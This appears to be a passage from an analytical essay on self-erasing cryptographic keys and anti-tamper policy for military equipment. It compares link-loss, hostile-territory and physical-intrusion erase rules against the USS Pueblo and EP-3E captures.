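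The key should last comfortably longer than the mission, or a jammer that blocks renewals will disable the machine. A drone on a six-hour flight might carry a key that lasts 12 hours. When the key expires, the machine should wipe only the working key. It should erase the stored key some days later if nobody has reauthorised the machine.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip in a data centre regularly send an "all OK" message, and that staff investigate any chip that misses one. This works because staff can walk over to the rack, but they can rarely get to a drone behind enemy lines to inspect it.

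A crew should be able to start any step early and delay the permanent ones. If a veto expires after five minutes unless someone renews it, the crew has control, but the model can still be erased if they are all unconscious. A captor could still force a prisoner to keep renewing the veto. The designers could limit the number of renewals, and a breach of the protected chip should override the veto.

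### What US anti-tamper policy leaves open

The US military calls its protection of weapons technology anti-tamper. The Department of Defense's public policy, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), is to "deter, impede, detect, and respond" to attempts to exploit critical program information, the sensitive technology inside its weapons. The amount of protection depends on the consequences of losing the information and on how exposed the weapon will be, which correspond loosely to L and p in the threshold formula. Nothing in the policy corresponds to the cost of a false alarm, except perhaps the requirement that protections be "cost-effective".

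*What Is Anti Tamper*, a web page from the Department of Defense's anti-tamper office, defines a response as "an action or a penalty taken upon a detection event". It does not specify what counts as a detection event, whether a person or a circuit should decide, how many false alarms are acceptable, or whether a crew may overrule the device.

The gap is an old one, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in an earlier report that the department had no department-wide direction for carrying out its anti-tamper policy. The department replied that a directive it was updating would address this, but GAO kept calling for immediate direction. The 2015 directive assigns responsibilities and calls for evaluations by people outside each weapons programme, but it does not settle who or what should give the trigger. It was last changed in December 2020, according to *DoW Issuances*, the official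 list from what is now the Department of War. The list has entries as recent as June 2026.

The missing rules may well exist in classified guidance or in the anti-tamper plans for individual weapons. Keeping exact sensor thresholds secret makes sense, because an adversary who knew them would know how to force a wipe. Publishing a maximum false-alarm rate or a rule about crew vetoes would reveal much less, and the rocket ranges publish comparable requirements.

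According to the U.S. Navy and NSA, an intelligence directive in force in 2001 required an aircrew to destroy its most sensitive intelligence material immediately if it expected to land in unfriendly territory. This trigger was sensible, but it depended on the crew knowing where the aircraft was going, and most of the EP-3E's crew didn't know that.

### Three rules replayed against the two captures

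We can compare simple automatic rules by supposing that both crews had kept their electronic secrets in devices that could erase themselves instantly. None of the rules could have destroyed the paper documents, which made up much of the loss in both cases.

| Rule | When it would have fired on the Pueblo | When it would have fired on the EP-3E |
|---|---|---|
| Erase on loss of link | About 2:32 p.m., as the North Koreans boarded | Between 0113Z and 0134Z, after the crew cut the radio's power |
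| Erase on entering hostile territory | Perhaps not until after the boarding | About 0130Z, a few minutes before landing |
| Erase on physical intrusion | About 1:30 p.m. for machines the crew hit, and after 2:32 for the rest | At 0105Z if the collision set it off, otherwise mostly after 0200Z |

The Pueblo's crew kept transmitting until the boarding, so a rule that erased the keys when the radio link was lost would have acted at almost the last possible moment, and the crew could have called for help until then. A designer might add a five-minute timer to avoid false alarms, but that would have given the boarding party five minutes with working keys. If the North Koreans had jammed the radio at noon, the rule would have erased the keys two and a half hours early.

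On the EP-3E, the rule would have worked because somebody made the mistake of cutting the radio's power. It would then have erased the two sensitive computers that China later got, but if it had also erased the radio's key, the crew couldn't have reported their landing. A more careful crew would have kept the radio working until about 0200Z, and the rule would have fired only as they handed over the aircraft. The choice of link also matters, because long-range high-frequency radio reception was already poor before the collision, and a rule tied to that radio might have wiped everything on an uneventful flight.

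**Hostile territory.** The Pueblo was in international waters when the boats arrived, and she followed them so slowly that she can't have gone much more than four nautical miles before the boarding. A boundary close to the coast might not have triggered a wipe in time, but one wide enough to cover her position would probably have wiped her equipment during normal eavesdropping, because her job was to sail near North Korea.

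The rule suits the EP-3E better. At four nautical miles a minute, the aircraft would have crossed the usual 12-mile limit about three minutes before reaching the coast. That would have left too little time to throw out paper but plenty to erase a computer. The rule would have needed an exception for the secure radio, which the crew used after landing.

On the Pueblo, the crew's own sledgehammers would have set off physical-intrusion sensors. That would have helped with the machines they meant to destroy, but a stray blow or bullet could also have wiped the cipher machine that kept the link open. Untouched machines would have kept their keys until someone opened them, so a captor who found one working could have used it before then.

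On the EP-3E, a sensor that reacted to shock or pressure would probably have triggered at the collision. If it had erased the radio's key, the distress call eight minutes later would have failed. A sensor that reacted only when the case was opened would have worked much better for the laptop that the crew stowed undamaged in the galley. China would have triggered the erasure by trying to remove the disks, as long as the laptop was locked and its battery lasted.

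A graded rule would have avoided most of these problems. After the first threat to open fire, at 12:27, Bucher could have ordered the working keys wiped from every machine except the one used for the radio link. If the boats had left, his crew could have restored the keys and gone back to eavesdropping that afternoon.

The EP-3E's planned track ran about 60 miles from Hainan, so the designers could have drawn a boundary 50 nautical miles from the island. The aircraft would have crossed it at about 0120Z. The analysis computers could then have wiped their working keys while a cabin alarm warned everyone that they were heading for China. The officer who kept the satchels aboard because he expected to ditch would have had several minutes to throw them out.
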